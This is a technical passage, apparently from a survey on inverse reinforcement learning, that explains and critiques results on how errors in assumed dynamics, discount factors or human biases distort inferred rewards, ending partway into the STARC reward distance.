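They call the bound tight and support this with an example. From the starting state, one action leads to a good state, worth 1 per step for ever, and the other leads to a bad state, worth −1 per step. The good action instead leads to the bad state 10 per cent of the time in the demonstrator's environment, but never in the learner's. The demonstrator always chooses the good action and still ends up in the bad state 10 per cent of the time, so the learner has to choose the bad action 10 per cent of the time to match those visits.

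With γ = 0.9, always choosing the good action would earn the learner 9, but its actual policy earns 7.2. The gap of 1.8 equals γ/(1 − γ) × d, so it is exactly proportional to the mismatch, and no valid bound could shrink faster as d goes to zero. The bound here is 18, ten times the real gap. Returns in this example can only range from −9 to 9, so 18 is already the largest possible gap and the bound adds no information. The example therefore confirms the dependence on d but not the second factor of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the bound becomes informative only when every probability is right to within about one percentage point.

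The theorem also assumes an optimal demonstrator. If the demonstrator follows an MCE policy instead, Viano and colleagues add a term that grows with the square root of the mismatch d and has (1 − γ)³ in the denominator. Reducing d to a hundredth of its size therefore reduces this term only to a tenth. Their supporting lemma also allows a term proportional to d, but with (1 − γ)⁴ in the denominator.

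### Good performance with a wrong reward

This theorem bounds how well the learner's policy performs in the learner's own environment, but not the error in the inferred reward. In the example, every policy passes through the starting state exactly once, so the reward assigned to that state has no effect on behaviour. The learner could infer a reward of zero or a million for that state, and the performance gap would be 1.8 either way. But if the inferred reward were a million and someone used it in an environment that allows staying in the starting state, an agent maximising that reward would never leave.

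The result is reassuring for imitation if the mismatch is small enough. It also gives some guidance to engineers who build a simulator of the demonstrator's environment and train the learner in it, because it specifies a sufficient level of accuracy for the simulator.

Viano and colleagues also measured performance in four gridworlds and a fifth grid with coloured objects, whose reward depended on the distances to the blue and green ones. The agent could move in four directions, but with some probability it jumped to a random cell instead. This probability ranged from 0 to 20 per cent for the demonstrator and from 0 to 10 per cent for the learner. The researchers scored each learned policy by its true reward in the learner's environment. The standard MCE algorithm did steadily worse as the difference between the two jump probabilities grew, in line with the theorem.

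Their robust algorithm did better under large mismatches. It models an opponent who takes control with probability 1 − α and makes the worst possible move, and it searches for a policy that reproduces the demonstrator's visits even with this interference. In the three-state example, an opponent who takes control 10 per cent of the time accounts for all the visits to the bad state, so the learner's own policy can always choose the good action and the gap disappears. In the grids, the robust algorithm stayed close to the performance of a policy optimised for the true reward, though it sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one when the demonstrator's environment had little noise. The main comparison uses the best of four values of α, which a user would not know in advance. Viano and colleagues suggest setting 1 − α to about half the estimated mismatch.

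### Mistaking a bias for noise

The demonstrators in that work understood their own environment. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated demonstrators who planned incorrectly, changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. Myopic demonstrators used too low a discount factor or looked only a few steps ahead. Overconfident demonstrators overestimated the probability of likely outcomes. For example, an overconfident commuter might treat a bus that is on time 80 per cent of the time as if it were on time 94 per cent of the time.

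One set of tests used 20 randomly generated decision processes, each with ten states and two actions. The reward consisted of three unknown numbers with four possible values each, giving 64 possible rewards. After observing up to 30 steps of behaviour, the learner used Bayes' rule to assign a probability to each of the 64. Its loss was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower was better. A learner that gave every reward the same probability would have a loss of ln 64, or 4.16.

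Chan and colleagues found that a learner that treats a biased demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational can do worse than one that ignores the behaviour. This can happen even if the learner is often right, because the loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. A learner that gave the true reward a probability of 0.5 in half the cases and 0.0001 in the other half would have an average loss of 4.95.

In one of their gridworlds, a myopic demonstrator walks to a nearby reward because a larger, more distant one is beyond its planning horizon. The learner assumes the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, so it infers from this choice that the nearby reward is not much smaller than the distant one.

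A bias can make behaviour more informative when the learner knows about it, so the harm comes from the learner's wrong model. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a learner that ignored the behaviour would have a loss of 1.39. A learner that knew how far ahead the driver planned had a loss of 0.69 when the driver planned three steps ahead and 1.38 when it planned seven. The driver that planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever its reward, while the one that planned three left the road to overtake if its reward gave enough weight to speed.

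Chan and colleagues also tested learners that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, such as a learner that correctly assumed the demonstrator was myopic but used the wrong discount factor. In many cases these learners did much better than those that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even assuming the wrong kind of myopia helped. This suggests that an approximately correct discount factor may be good enough, though the experiments do not show how the learner's error depends on the error in the discount factor.

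### How a tiny error can ruin the inference

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, set out to find that dependence. They describe the reward with a list of parameters θ, such as the value of reaching a goal. The learner has a model π̃ of how a person with any given θ would behave, and chooses the θ̃ that makes the observed actions most probable. The person's true parameters are θ\*, and the person actually follows a different policy, π\*. Hong and colleagues measure the error in the reward as the squared distance between θ̃ and θ\*.

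They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ π\*(a|s) log(π\*(a|s)/π̃(a|s)), summing over all actions a.

This is zero when the two policies agree in state s, and it grows as the model gives less probability to what the person does. Hong and colleagues use two versions. The worst-case divergence is the largest D over all states and all possible rewards. The average divergence is the mean of D under the true reward only, with each state weighted by how often the person visits it.

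Their first theorem is a negative result. For any decision process with continuous actions, any model, any set of observations and any positive number ε, there is a possible demonstrator whose worst-case divergence from the model is below ε but whose true reward parameters are far from the ones the learner infers. The result doesn't depend on unlucky observations, since every observed action is the one this demonstrator was most likely to take in that state.

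The proof constructs the demonstrator after seeing the data:

1. Run the learner and note its estimate θ̃.
2. Choose a θ\* far away from θ̃.
3. Let the demonstrator behave exactly as the model predicts for every reward except θ\*.
4. For θ\*, make the probability density very high in a tiny interval around each observed action.

The observed actions are now most probable under θ\*, so a learner with the right model would infer θ\*. But this learner's model lacks those intervals, so the learner still infers θ̃. Narrower intervals bring the two policies closer together, and with n observations a width proportional to ε/n is enough to get the divergence below ε.

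Hong and colleagues slightly overstate the squared error when they say it exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two possible values of θ. If the learner's estimate is in the middle of the possible range, the true value is at most half the range away, so the squared error is at most a quarter of that largest squared distance. Even an error of that size would make the inference worthless for most purposes.

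The paper illustrates the construction with a single decision, in which a person picks a number between 0 and 1. The reward favours low numbers when θ is near 0 and high numbers when θ is near 1. The learner sees one choice, near 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, but people with such a θ overestimate the value of numbers in a tiny interval around the observed choice, which multiplies the probability density there by a billion.

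This demonstrator is less typical than it sounds. Suppose the interval is 10⁻¹³ wide. The demonstrator's single most likely choice lies inside it, but it picks from the interval less than once in 10,000 tries and otherwise mostly picks low numbers. Learners would rarely see such data. The construction also needs continuous actions, because with a short list of actions, making one much more probable would noticeably change the policy.

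Hong and colleagues therefore consider this failure possible but unlikely in practice. It also involves a bias that can take any form, and the proof does not show that a wrong transition function or discount factor could produce that bias.

### When the reward error stays in proportion

Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that both policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters θ. This means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with some fixed curvature c. The curve can have only one peak, so once an action starts to become less likely as a parameter increases, increasing the parameter further can't make it more likely again.

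This often holds. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But Hong and colleagues found a simple exception in a three-by-three grid, where going up from the central cell gives access to two rewards, one worth θ and the other worth 10 − θ. The value of going up is the larger of the two. If the best alternative is worth 6, going up is better when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

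A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 and just these two options would go up 88 per cent of the time when θ is 2, 27 per cent when it is 5, and 88 per cent again when it is 8. If a learner sees the person go up 88 per cent of the time, θ = 2 and θ = 8 explain this equally well. A tiny flaw in the learner's model could make 8 fit slightly better than 2, and the estimate would jump from 2 to 8. With a single peak, a small change in the model can't cause such a jump.

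Under log-concavity, Hong and colleagues proved that

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

The proof for unlimited data has three steps. Let L(θ) be the average of −log π̃ over the observed actions, so a better fit has a lower L.

1. The learner's estimate θ̃ is the lowest point of L. Since L curves upwards with curvature at least c, L(θ\*) is higher than L(θ̃) by at least c/2 times the squared distance between them.
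2. No model can predict a person's actions better on average than the person's true policy, so L(θ̃) is at least as large as the loss of the true policy.
3. The squared distance times c/2 is therefore at most L(θ\*) minus the loss of the true policy, and that difference is the average divergence.

The commuter shows how this works. Suppose that the learner knows the rewards of the two rides (−1 for the bus and −3 for the bicycle) and the discount factor of 0.9, and wants to infer θ, the value of arriving early. If p is the punctuality of the bus, the log odds of taking it are

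2 − 0.9 × (1 − p) × θ.

The commuter believes p is 0.8 and has a θ of 10, so the log odds of taking the bus are 0.2 and the commuter takes it on 55 per cent of mornings. A learner that assumes p is 0.81 infers a θ of 10.5, and one that assumes 0.9 infers 20. The error in θ is roughly proportional to the error in p for small errors in p, and grows faster for large ones.

For the second learner, the divergence between the two policies is 0.094. If θ can lie anywhere between 0 and 20, c is about 0.00085. The theorem then gives an upper bound of 222 on the squared error, and the actual squared error is 100.

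The curvature c matters as much as the divergence, and it is low when behaviour depends only weakly on the reward. Suppose the commuter instead believes that the bus is punctual 98 per cent of the time, and the learner assumes 99. The learner again infers 20 instead of 10, although its error about the bus is only a tenth as large. Choices between two almost equally reliable options reveal little about the value of punctuality, so c has fallen to a hundredth of its previous value. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee may be too weak to use when c is very small.

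### What the bounds allow for dynamics and discounting

Two corollaries apply the theorem to errors in the assumed dynamics or discount factor. Both assume that the demonstrator follows the MCE model and that the learner uses the same model with different beliefs about the dynamics or a different discount factor. |A| is the number of actions.

For the dynamics, let Δ be the mismatch between the believed and assumed transition functions, measured in the same way as Viano and colleagues' d. Then

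average divergence ≤ 2|A|Rmax/(1 − γ)² × Δ.

For discounting, let γ\* be the demonstrator's discount factor and γ̃ the learner's. Then

average divergence ≤ 2|A|Rmax/((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)) × |γ̃ − γ\*|.

The two proofs are nearly the same. An error changes the value of the next state by an amount proportional to the size of the error and to the largest possible value, Rmax/(1 − γ). The same error recurs at every later step, and adding up the discounted effects gives the second factor of 1/(1 − γ). The number of actions matters because the probability of each action depends on the Q-values of all the other actions.

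These factors are large. With five actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and γ = 0.99, the factor for the dynamics is

2 × 5 × 1/0.01² = 100,000.

Suppose the learner is wrong by ten percentage points about one outcome, so that Δ is 0.2. The corollary then limits the divergence to 20,000. But under these assumptions the Q-values of two actions can never differ by more than 200, so the divergence can't exceed about 202 whatever the learner believes. The corollary improves on that limit only when the learner's probabilities are right to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

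The bound for discounting can also exceed the largest possible divergence. It is 500, for example, when the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and the demonstrator's is 0.98. The bounds are loose in small problems too. For the learner that assumed the bus was punctual 90 per cent of the time, the first corollary gives a bound of 800, more than 8,000 times the actual divergence.

Another weakness is that the corollaries and the theorem together bound the *squared* error in θ in proportion to the mistake, so the error itself is bounded only in proportion to the mistake's square root. To halve the guaranteed error, the mistake must be four times smaller. The commuter's error shrank faster because, for small mistakes, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the mistake, and the corollaries do not use this fact.

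The corollaries therefore show that as the mistake goes to zero, so does the divergence and, with log-concavity, the reward error. They are of little use for deciding whether a particular model is accurate enough.

### Tests in simulation and with people

Because the bounds are so loose, Hong and colleagues relied on experiments to see how large the errors are in practice. Every experiment inferred a single number:

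| Task | Unknown number | Where the demonstrator departs from the learner's model |
|---|---|---|
| Three gridworlds | reward at the goal | believes it slips less often than it does, or discounts too heavily |
| Lunar Lander, simulated players | horizontal position of the landing pad | misjudges sideways thrust, or has not finished learning the game |
| Lunar Lander, human players | horizontal position of the landing pad | whatever 10 people got wrong |

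The gridworlds measured eight cells by four. The goal was worth 3, a waypoint closer to the start was worth 1, and lava trapped the agent with a reward of 0. The agent slipped on 30 per cent of moves and went in a direction it had not chosen. The three grids differed in the location of the waypoint. The learner knew everything except the reward at the goal, which it chose from 64 values between 1 and 4. Hong and colleagues calculated how often the demonstrator would visit each cell instead of sampling its behaviour, so the results contained no sampling error.

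An overconfident demonstrator, who underestimated the chance of slipping, went for the goal even when the waypoint was much safer. A learner that assumes the demonstrator knows the real risk can explain this choice only by a higher reward at the goal. A myopic demonstrator settled for the waypoint, which leads the learner to infer a lower reward at the goal.

For both biases, the divergence and the reward error grew less than proportionally as the bias increased, and small divergences went with small reward errors. In one grid, both the reward error and the divergence rose faster with the dynamics mistake than in the others. The divergence therefore predicted the reward error better than the size of the mistake did, which makes sense because a false belief about slipping matters only if it changes what the demonstrator does.

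In Lunar Lander, the simulated players chose how much thrust to apply in each direction. Hong and colleagues trained some players with a false value for the sideways acceleration per unit of power, and these players did not move far enough sideways to reach the pad. Other players had the right physics but had stopped training early. A learner that assumed near-optimal play had to infer from 10,000 observed actions which of 32 positions the players were trying to land on. For both kinds of player, the reward error again grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

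For the last experiment, Hong and colleagues recorded 10 people playing a version with simpler controls and trained one policy to imitate all of them. They tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, much like the players in Reddy and colleagues' earlier study. The learner's model mixed near-optimal play with the imitated human policy. As the human policy's share increased, both the divergence and the reward error fell. Hong and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping the model near-optimal and making the demonstrator gradually more human, with similar results.

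This is good evidence that these particular biases do not produce the adversarial case. The human experiment is a fairly easy test, because mixing in more of the true policy improves the model in every situation at once, whereas a researcher who refines a model of human behaviour may correct one mistake while leaving or introducing another.

Inferring a single number also makes the task much easier. The learner already knew the form of the reward and could be wrong only about one value within a fixed range, so it could not compensate for a false belief by changing the rewards of many states, as a learner with an unrestricted reward function can. Hong and colleagues rule out that ambiguity by assuming that the data determine θ uniquely. They call this assumption rather strong, and it matters a great deal in later work. They also warn that someone who relies on the linear bound where log-concavity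 fails could get a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

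## 2022 to 2023: no standard model tolerates an error if the policy ordering must be exact

In a paper released in December 2022, Skalse and Abate dropped Hong and colleagues' assumption of a unique reward and allowed any reward R(s,a,s′). They asked which mistakes a learner can make about the demonstrator and still be certain to get the preferences right. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at the artificial intelligence conference AAAI in 2023.

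### When a model tolerates an error

Let f be the learner's behavioural model, written as a function from rewards to policies, and let g be the process that really produces the behaviour. A demonstrator with reward R\* follows the policy g(R\*). The learner, which has unlimited data, infers some reward R′ for which its own model predicts that policy:

f(R′) = g(R\*).

Different algorithms will pick different solutions. Skalse and Abate wanted results that hold for every algorithm, so they require all the solutions to be acceptable. In their definition, f is robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

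1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
2. The model f can produce every policy that g can produce.
3. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
4. f and g are not the same function.

The first condition matters most. The second ensures that the learner never observes behaviour that its model rules out. For example, the Boltzmann-rational model gives every action some chance, so it rules out a commuter who never cycles. Skalse and Abate think one could often drop this condition, because a sensible algorithm would treat "never" as "very rarely". The third condition means that the learner would succeed if its model were right.

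Two rewards can be equivalent in a weaker sense, if they have the same optimal policies, or in a stronger sense, if they put all policies in the same order. Suppose the commuter can also take a taxi. One reward makes the bus worth 6.2, the bicycle 6.0 and the taxi 3.0. Another makes the taxi worth 6.1 and leaves the rest unchanged. Taking the bus every day is the only optimal policy under both, so they are equivalent in the weaker sense, but not in the stronger one, because only the second ranks the taxi above the bicycle. That difference matters if the bus is on strike, or if whoever uses the reward can't find the optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues had already suggested preserving the whole ordering for the second reason, since reinforcement learning algorithms often stop short of an optimum.

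Both standards depend on the environment in which one compares the policies, so each comes with its own τ and γ.

The main tool is a lemma. Call a change to a reward harmless if the new reward is always equivalent to the old one. Provided f meets the third condition, f is robust to g exactly when g is different from f and

g(R) = f(t(R)) for some harmless change t.

This means the demonstrator must behave exactly as the learner's model would predict for some reward equivalent to the demonstrator's own. To prove the result, first suppose f is robust to g. By the second condition, for every R some reward t(R) makes f produce the policy g(R), and by the first, t(R) is equivalent to R. Conversely, suppose g(R) = f(t(R)) with t harmless. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then f(R₁) = f(t(R₂)), so R₁ is equivalent to t(R₂), which is equivalent to R₂.

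One can therefore find everything a model tolerates by listing the harmless changes and checking how each affects the model's predictions. If a harmless change alters the predicted policy, the model tolerates a demonstrator who follows the altered policy. If no harmless change alters the model's predictions, the model tolerates nothing.

### What each model tolerates

The optimality model falls into that last category. Skalse and Abate treat its prediction as the set of optimal actions in each state. Two rewards give the same sets exactly when they have the same optimal policies, so no harmless change alters the prediction, and the lemma leaves no room for any g other than f. For the stronger standard the model fails even when it is correct. There are only finitely many ways to choose a set of optimal actions for each state, but infinitely many policy orderings, so the learner can't tell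 them all apart. (The one exception, which Skalse and Abate added in 2024, is a process with one state and two actions.)

Under the stronger standard, the harmless changes to the reward are shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. Of these, only scaling alters a Boltzmann-rational policy, and it has the same effect as changing β, so the model tolerates a wrong β and no other error. If the commuter's β is 2 and the learner assumes 1, the learner infers that the bus is better than the bicycle by 0.4 instead of 0.2, but still ranks them correctly. The model tolerates a wrong β even if the true β depends on the reward, as it might if people choose more carefully when more is at stake.

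Under the weaker standard, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates much more error. It gives the right optimal policies for any demonstrator who takes every action with some probability and the optimal actions most often. Suppose a commuter takes the bus, the best option, on 80 per cent of mornings and splits the rest evenly between the bicycle and the taxi. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality correctly infers that the bus is best, but wrongly infers that the bicycle and the taxi are equally good.

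This is encouraging for learning from real people, whose choices won't follow an exact exponential formula. But the demonstrator has to favour the best action in every state, which rules out people who repeatedly make the same mistake, as well as MCE demonstrators. The MCE traveller from the first section was more likely to choose the station with two decent trains than the one with the best train. A Boltzmann-rational learner would wrongly infer that the station with two decent trains was the better choice.

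MCE tolerates a wrong α for the same reason that the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates a wrong β. Under the stronger standard, it tolerates no other error. Under the weaker standard, it tolerates some others, but Skalse and Abate could find no intuitive description of them. Even then, it does not tolerate mistaking a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator for an MCE one. Robustness under this definition is symmetric when two models can produce the same policies, as these can, so MCE could tolerate this error only if the Boltzmann-rational model tolerated the reverse, which it does not.

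| The learner's error | Optimality | Boltzmann-rational | MCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong β or α | no such parameter | right ordering | right ordering |
| demonstrator merely takes the best action most often | no guarantee | right optimal policies only | no guarantee |
| wrong τ | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| wrong γ | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Both random models tolerate an error in their randomness, and this is not a coincidence. Skalse and Abate later proved that a model predicts the same policy for every reward if it is continuous, meaning that tiny changes to the reward cause only tiny changes to the policy, and if multiplying the reward by a positive constant never changes the predicted policy. The proof scales any reward towards zero. The predicted policy stays the same along the way, so by continuity it must equal the policy for a reward of zero.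 The predictions of a useful continuous model must therefore depend on the reward's scale, which does not affect how the reward orders policies.

### Why a wrong transition function is not tolerated

The results for the individual models already show that they can't tolerate errors in τ or γ, because every demonstrator a model tolerates under either standard plans with the learner's own τ and γ. For MCE, the results cover only the stronger standard. Skalse and Abate then proved a more general theorem that doesn't depend on a model's formula. If S′-redistribution never affects a model's predictions, the model can't tolerate a wrong τ, even under the weaker standard.

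The proof uses an earlier result by Skalse and colleagues. If two transition functions assign different probabilities to an action's outcomes, one can adjust the rewards for those outcomes so that the expected reward stays the same under one function and takes any chosen value under the other. This works because two different lists of probabilities can't be multiples of each other, as both add up to 1. Setting the two expected rewards therefore gives two independent linear equations, which always have a solution.

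Suppose the learner assumes dynamics τ₁, the demonstrator plans with τ₂, and someone uses the inferred reward in an environment with dynamics τ₃. Since τ₁ and τ₂ differ, τ₃ must differ from at least one of them.

1. Suppose τ₃ differs from τ₁. Take any reward that fits the behaviour and redistribute it under τ₁. The learner's model predicts the same policy as before, so the new reward fits too. But its expected values under τ₃ can be anything wherever τ₁ and τ₃ disagree, so some of the rewards that fit have different optimal policies. They can't all be equivalent to the true one.
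2. Suppose τ₃ differs from τ₂. By the same argument, there are two demonstrators who behave identically although their rewards have different optimal policies under τ₃. Whatever the learner infers will be wrong for at least one of them.

The commuter illustrates both cases. For the first, suppose the bus is punctual 80 per cent of the time, the commuter knows this, and the learner assumes 90. We saw earlier that the learner may infer a reward of −1.9 for taking the bus. It could equally well infer −2.9 for a punctual bus and 7.1 for a late one, because

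0.9 × (−2.9) + 0.1 × 7.1 = −1.9.

At the real 80 per cent, the bus is worth 5.3 under the flat reward and 6.3 under the uneven one, while the bicycle is worth 6.0 under both. The bicycle is therefore the better way to get to work under the flat reward and the bus is better under the uneven one, but the learner has no way to choose between the two rewards.

For the second, suppose the bus is punctual 90 per cent of the time and the learner knows this, but the commuter believes the figure is 80 per cent. One possible commuter has the usual reward of −1 for any bus ride. Another has −5 for a punctual bus and 15 for a late one, which also averages −1 at 80 per cent. Both take the bus on 55 per cent of mornings. At the true 90 per cent, the bus is worth 7.1 to the first commuter but only 5.1 to the second, who would do better to cycle.

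In the second case, even a learner that also assumed 80 per cent, and so had exactly the right model of this behaviour, couldn't tell which commuter it was watching. Sharing the demonstrator's false belief can therefore lead to the right reward, as in the first section, but it doesn't guarantee a reward that works in the real environment once rewards may depend on the outcome of an action. Skalse and Abate conclude more generally that none of the standard models can guarantee that a reward learned under one τ or γ will have the right optimal policies under another; the only change that is always safe is a change in the starting states.

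Skalse and Abate give a more extreme example, in which an agent moves around a slippery grid. When the agent tries to go in one direction, it moves that way or along one of the two adjacent diagonals, each with probability 1/3. One reward that fits their description gives 1 for any step that ends further right and −1 for any that ends further left. Another gives −1 for a step straight to the right and 2 for each diagonal step to the right, with the signs reversed for steps to the left. Both average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for the other two actions, so they produce the same behaviour. On a grid that isn't slippery there are no diagonal steps, and the second reward makes the agent go left.

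### Why a wrong discount factor is not tolerated

Skalse and Abate also show that a model can't tolerate a wrong γ if potential shaping never affects its predictions. The result requires that the choice of action affects what happens next in at least one state. Otherwise, γ has no influence on which policies are optimal.

Suppose the learner assumes γ₁, and someone uses the inferred reward with a different discount factor γ₂.

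1. Since actions matter, some policies enter a certain state more often, or sooner, than others do. Skalse and Abate derive this from Ng and Russell's condition for optimality. If there were no such state, every policy would be optimal for every reward that depends only on the current state, and the condition would then force all actions to have identical transition probabilities.
2. Shape the reward with a potential of X on that state and 0 elsewhere. Entering the state now earns an extra γ₁X, and leaving it costs X. The learner's model predicts the same policy as before.
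3. Let n be the discounted number of times a policy enters the state, using γ₂. The advances add γ₁Xn to the policy's return. The repayments come one step later, so they subtract γ₂Xn. Apart from a constant for episodes that start in the state, the return changes by (γ₁ − γ₂)Xn.
4. Because n differs between policies, a large enough X with the right sign makes some previously optimal policy worse than another.

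The rest of the argument is the same as for τ. Whichever γ people use to judge the reward, it differs from the learner's or from the demonstrator's, so either the rewards that fit contradict one another or two different demonstrators look alike.

Suppose the commuter's discount factor is 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.8. Two of the rewards that the learner might infer are:

| | X = 10 | X = −10 |
|---|---|---|
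| bus, punctual | 7.8 | −8.2 |
| bus, late | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| bicycle | 6.0 | −10.0 |
| carrying on after an early arrival | 0 | 20.0 |
| value of bus and bicycle at γ = 0.8 | 6.2 and 6.0 | 6.2 and 6.0 |
| value of bus and bicycle at γ = 0.9 | 6.2 and 6.0 | 7.8 and 8.0 |

The learner calculates with a discount factor of 0.8 and finds no difference between the two columns. At the commuter's real discount factor, the bicycle is the better choice in the second column.

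Skalse and Abate were quite surprised that the discount factor γ has to be right, since researchers tend to pick it arbitrarily. They were less surprised that the transition dynamics τ have to be right.

### What a model would need to escape

The theorem has few premises, so it covers many models that nobody has yet written down. Redistribution leaves every Q-function unchanged, so a policy computed from a Q-function does not change either, whatever rule turns values into choices. Skalse and Abate state as a corollary that no model that derives its policy from a Q-function tolerates a wrong τ.

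Shaping shifts the Q-values of all the actions in a state by the same amount, −Φ(s). It therefore doesn't change the behaviour of a demonstrator who discounts exponentially and chooses by comparing actions.

A model falls outside the theorem only if behaviour in it depends on features of the reward that don't affect the policy ordering. For τ, the model could describe a risk-averse commuter, who might cycle more often if a punctual bus cost nothing and a late one cost 5, as in the first section's example of redistribution. For γ, it could describe someone who likes being paid in advance even when the later repayment cancels the advance exactly. The theorem doesn't show whether such models tolerate errors, so one would still have to check them with the lemma.

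Another solution is to collect different data. Skalse and colleagues studied learners that ask people to compare fragments of experience, which can be as short as a single step. Asking whether a punctual bus ride is better than a late one reveals the difference in reward that redistribution hides. With unlimited comparisons of all possible fragments, and answers that follow the Boltzmann formula, the learner can recover the reward of every transition that can occur. This result depends heavily on the formula, because the learner infers how much better one fragment is from how often people prefer the worse one. The method also requires someone to answer questions, so it isn't inference from behaviour alone.

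### Rewards on a single transition

The counterexamples in both proofs are rewards that the learner might infer or the demonstrator might have. Knowing in advance that the reward belongs to a smaller set may rule them all out. Skalse and Abate give the example of rewards that are zero on all transitions but one. Shaping spreads reward over the steps into and out of a state, so no two rewards in this set differ by shaping. The theorem about γ therefore doesn't apply to this set, and a model may still give the right optimal policies when γ is wrong.

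They explain this by saying that γ no longer affects which policies are optimal if only one transition carries a reward. That is true when every action has a certain outcome, but not in general. With certain outcomes and a positive reward, the best policy is to reach the reward as fast as possible, whatever the discount factor. But suppose the commuter's only reward is 10 for the coffee after an early arrival. A shortcut gets there in one step but fails half the time, and a safe route always works but takes two steps longer. The safe route is better only when γ² is above 0.5, which is the case at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.6.

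Even with this restriction, a learner with the wrong γ can infer a badly wrong reward. A Boltzmann-rational commuter with γ = 0.9 and β = 1 takes the safe route on about 94 per cent of mornings. A learner that assumes γ = 0.6, and is told that only the coffee carries a reward, predicts that anyone who likes coffee will prefer the shortcut. The only coffee reward that fits the commuter's choices is about −33, so the learner infers that the commuter hates the coffee and takes the safe route to delay it.

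In their 2024 version, Skalse and Abate leave out the explanation and say only that the theorem doesn't apply to such rewards, so a model may tolerate some error in γ. Few human preferences concern a single transition, and they also point out that the restriction helps only if the true reward belongs to the set and the learner always picks from it.

### The case they left open

All these results demand exact agreement, so a learner that misranks two policies whose returns differ by a thousandth fails, as does one that reverses the whole ordering. Skalse and Abate therefore added that if the assumed τ and γ are close to the true ones, the inferred reward's optimal policies and policy ordering will presumably be similar to the true reward's. They didn't prove this, and suggested revisiting the theorem with a measure of distance between rewards in place of equivalence. They did so in 2024 and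 found that even an arbitrarily small error in τ or γ removes the guarantee that the inferred reward is close to the true one.

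## 2024: small errors can produce large differences in reward

Checking whether a nearly correct τ or γ leads to a nearly correct reward requires a way to measure how close two rewards are. One measure is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two rewards over all transitions. Hong and colleagues used the square of this distance for their reward parameters. Skalse and Abate reject it because it can be large when two rewards rank all policies alike and tiny when they rank them in opposite orders.

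Suppose the commuter can go by bus, bicycle or taxi, all three are certain to arrive on time, and nothing that happens afterwards matters. The reward is 2 for the bus, 1 for the bicycle and 0 for the taxi.

- Rewards of 20, 10 and 0 are at a distance of 20.1, although they rank every policy in the same order.
- Rewards of 102, 101 and 100 are at a distance of 173, and they also rank every policy in the same order.
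- Rewards of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 are only 0.04 away from rewards of −0.02, −0.01 and 0, although these two rank every policy in opposite orders.

The objection is weaker against Hong and colleagues' experiments, because only one number was unknown and the known rewards fixed the scale. It matters when any reward function is possible.

### Building the STARC distance

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this by standardising both rewards before comparing them. STARC stands for "standardised reward comparison" and refers to a family of distances. The one used in the 2024 theorems takes three steps to compute.

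Shaping and redistribution don't affect the policy ordering, so many rewards are interchangeable. This step removes those differences by choosing, from all the rewards that shaping and redistribution can produce, the one with the smallest sum of squares. For the three certain options, this means subtracting the average, so 2, 1, 0 and 102, 101, 100 both become 1, 0, −1. If an action has several possible outcomes, the step also determines how to divide the reward among them. For example, if a bus is punctual 80 per cent of the time and has an average reward of −1, the smallest version under redistribution alone is −1.18 for a punctual bus and −0.29 for a late one.

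The next step removes the scale by dividing the result by its length, which is the square root of its sum of squares. The length of 1, 0, −1 is √2, so it becomes 0.71, 0, −0.71. Starting from 20, 10, 0 gives the same values. A reward that makes all policies equally good becomes zero in the first step and stays zero.

**Measure.** Take the straight-line distance between the two results and halve it.

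A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way, and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. The distance depends on the environment because shaping depends on γ and redistribution depends on τ, so two rewards can be at distance 0 in one environment and 1 in another.

### What a distance of 0.5 means

After the second step, every reward that is not zero lies on a sphere of radius 1. If θ is the angle between two standardised rewards, half the straight-line distance between them is

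d = sin(θ/2).

With only three options the sphere is a circle, and one can check the scale by hand:

| Rewards for bus, bicycle and taxi | Angle from 2, 1, 0 | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 10, 0 | 0° | 0 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 60° | 0.5 |
| 3, 0, 3 | 90° | 0.71 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 120° | 0.87 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 180° | 1 |

A distance of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, which here means swapping the commuter's first and second choices. Rewards at right angles are about 0.71 apart, so Skalse and Abate are imprecise when they call rewards at a distance of 0.5 "nearly orthogonal". In an environment with many states, two random rewards are usually close to a right angle, so the typical distance should also be about 0.71, rather than the roughly 0.5 they give for almost all pairs. The distance is exactly 0.5 in one special case, between any ordinary reward and one that makes all policies equal.

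An experiment by Skalse and colleagues is weak evidence for the figure of 0.71. In a simulated reaching task, they estimated the distance between the real reward and a randomly generated one as 0.69 (1.38 before halving). But sampling noise pulled their estimates towards the middle of the scale. They estimated 0.45 instead of 0 for a reward that differed from the real one only by shaping, and 0.85 instead of 1 for the exact opposite of the real reward.

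An error of 0.5 is therefore serious, but a reward with that error is still usually closer to the true reward than a random guess.

### How the distance limits regret

Someone who uses the wrong reward may switch to a worse policy without noticing. Let J₁ be the expected return under the true reward R₁ and J₂ the expected return under the inferred reward R₂. If R₂ favours policy π₂ over π₁, or is indifferent between them, the regret from switching to π₂ is J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂). Skalse and colleagues proved that

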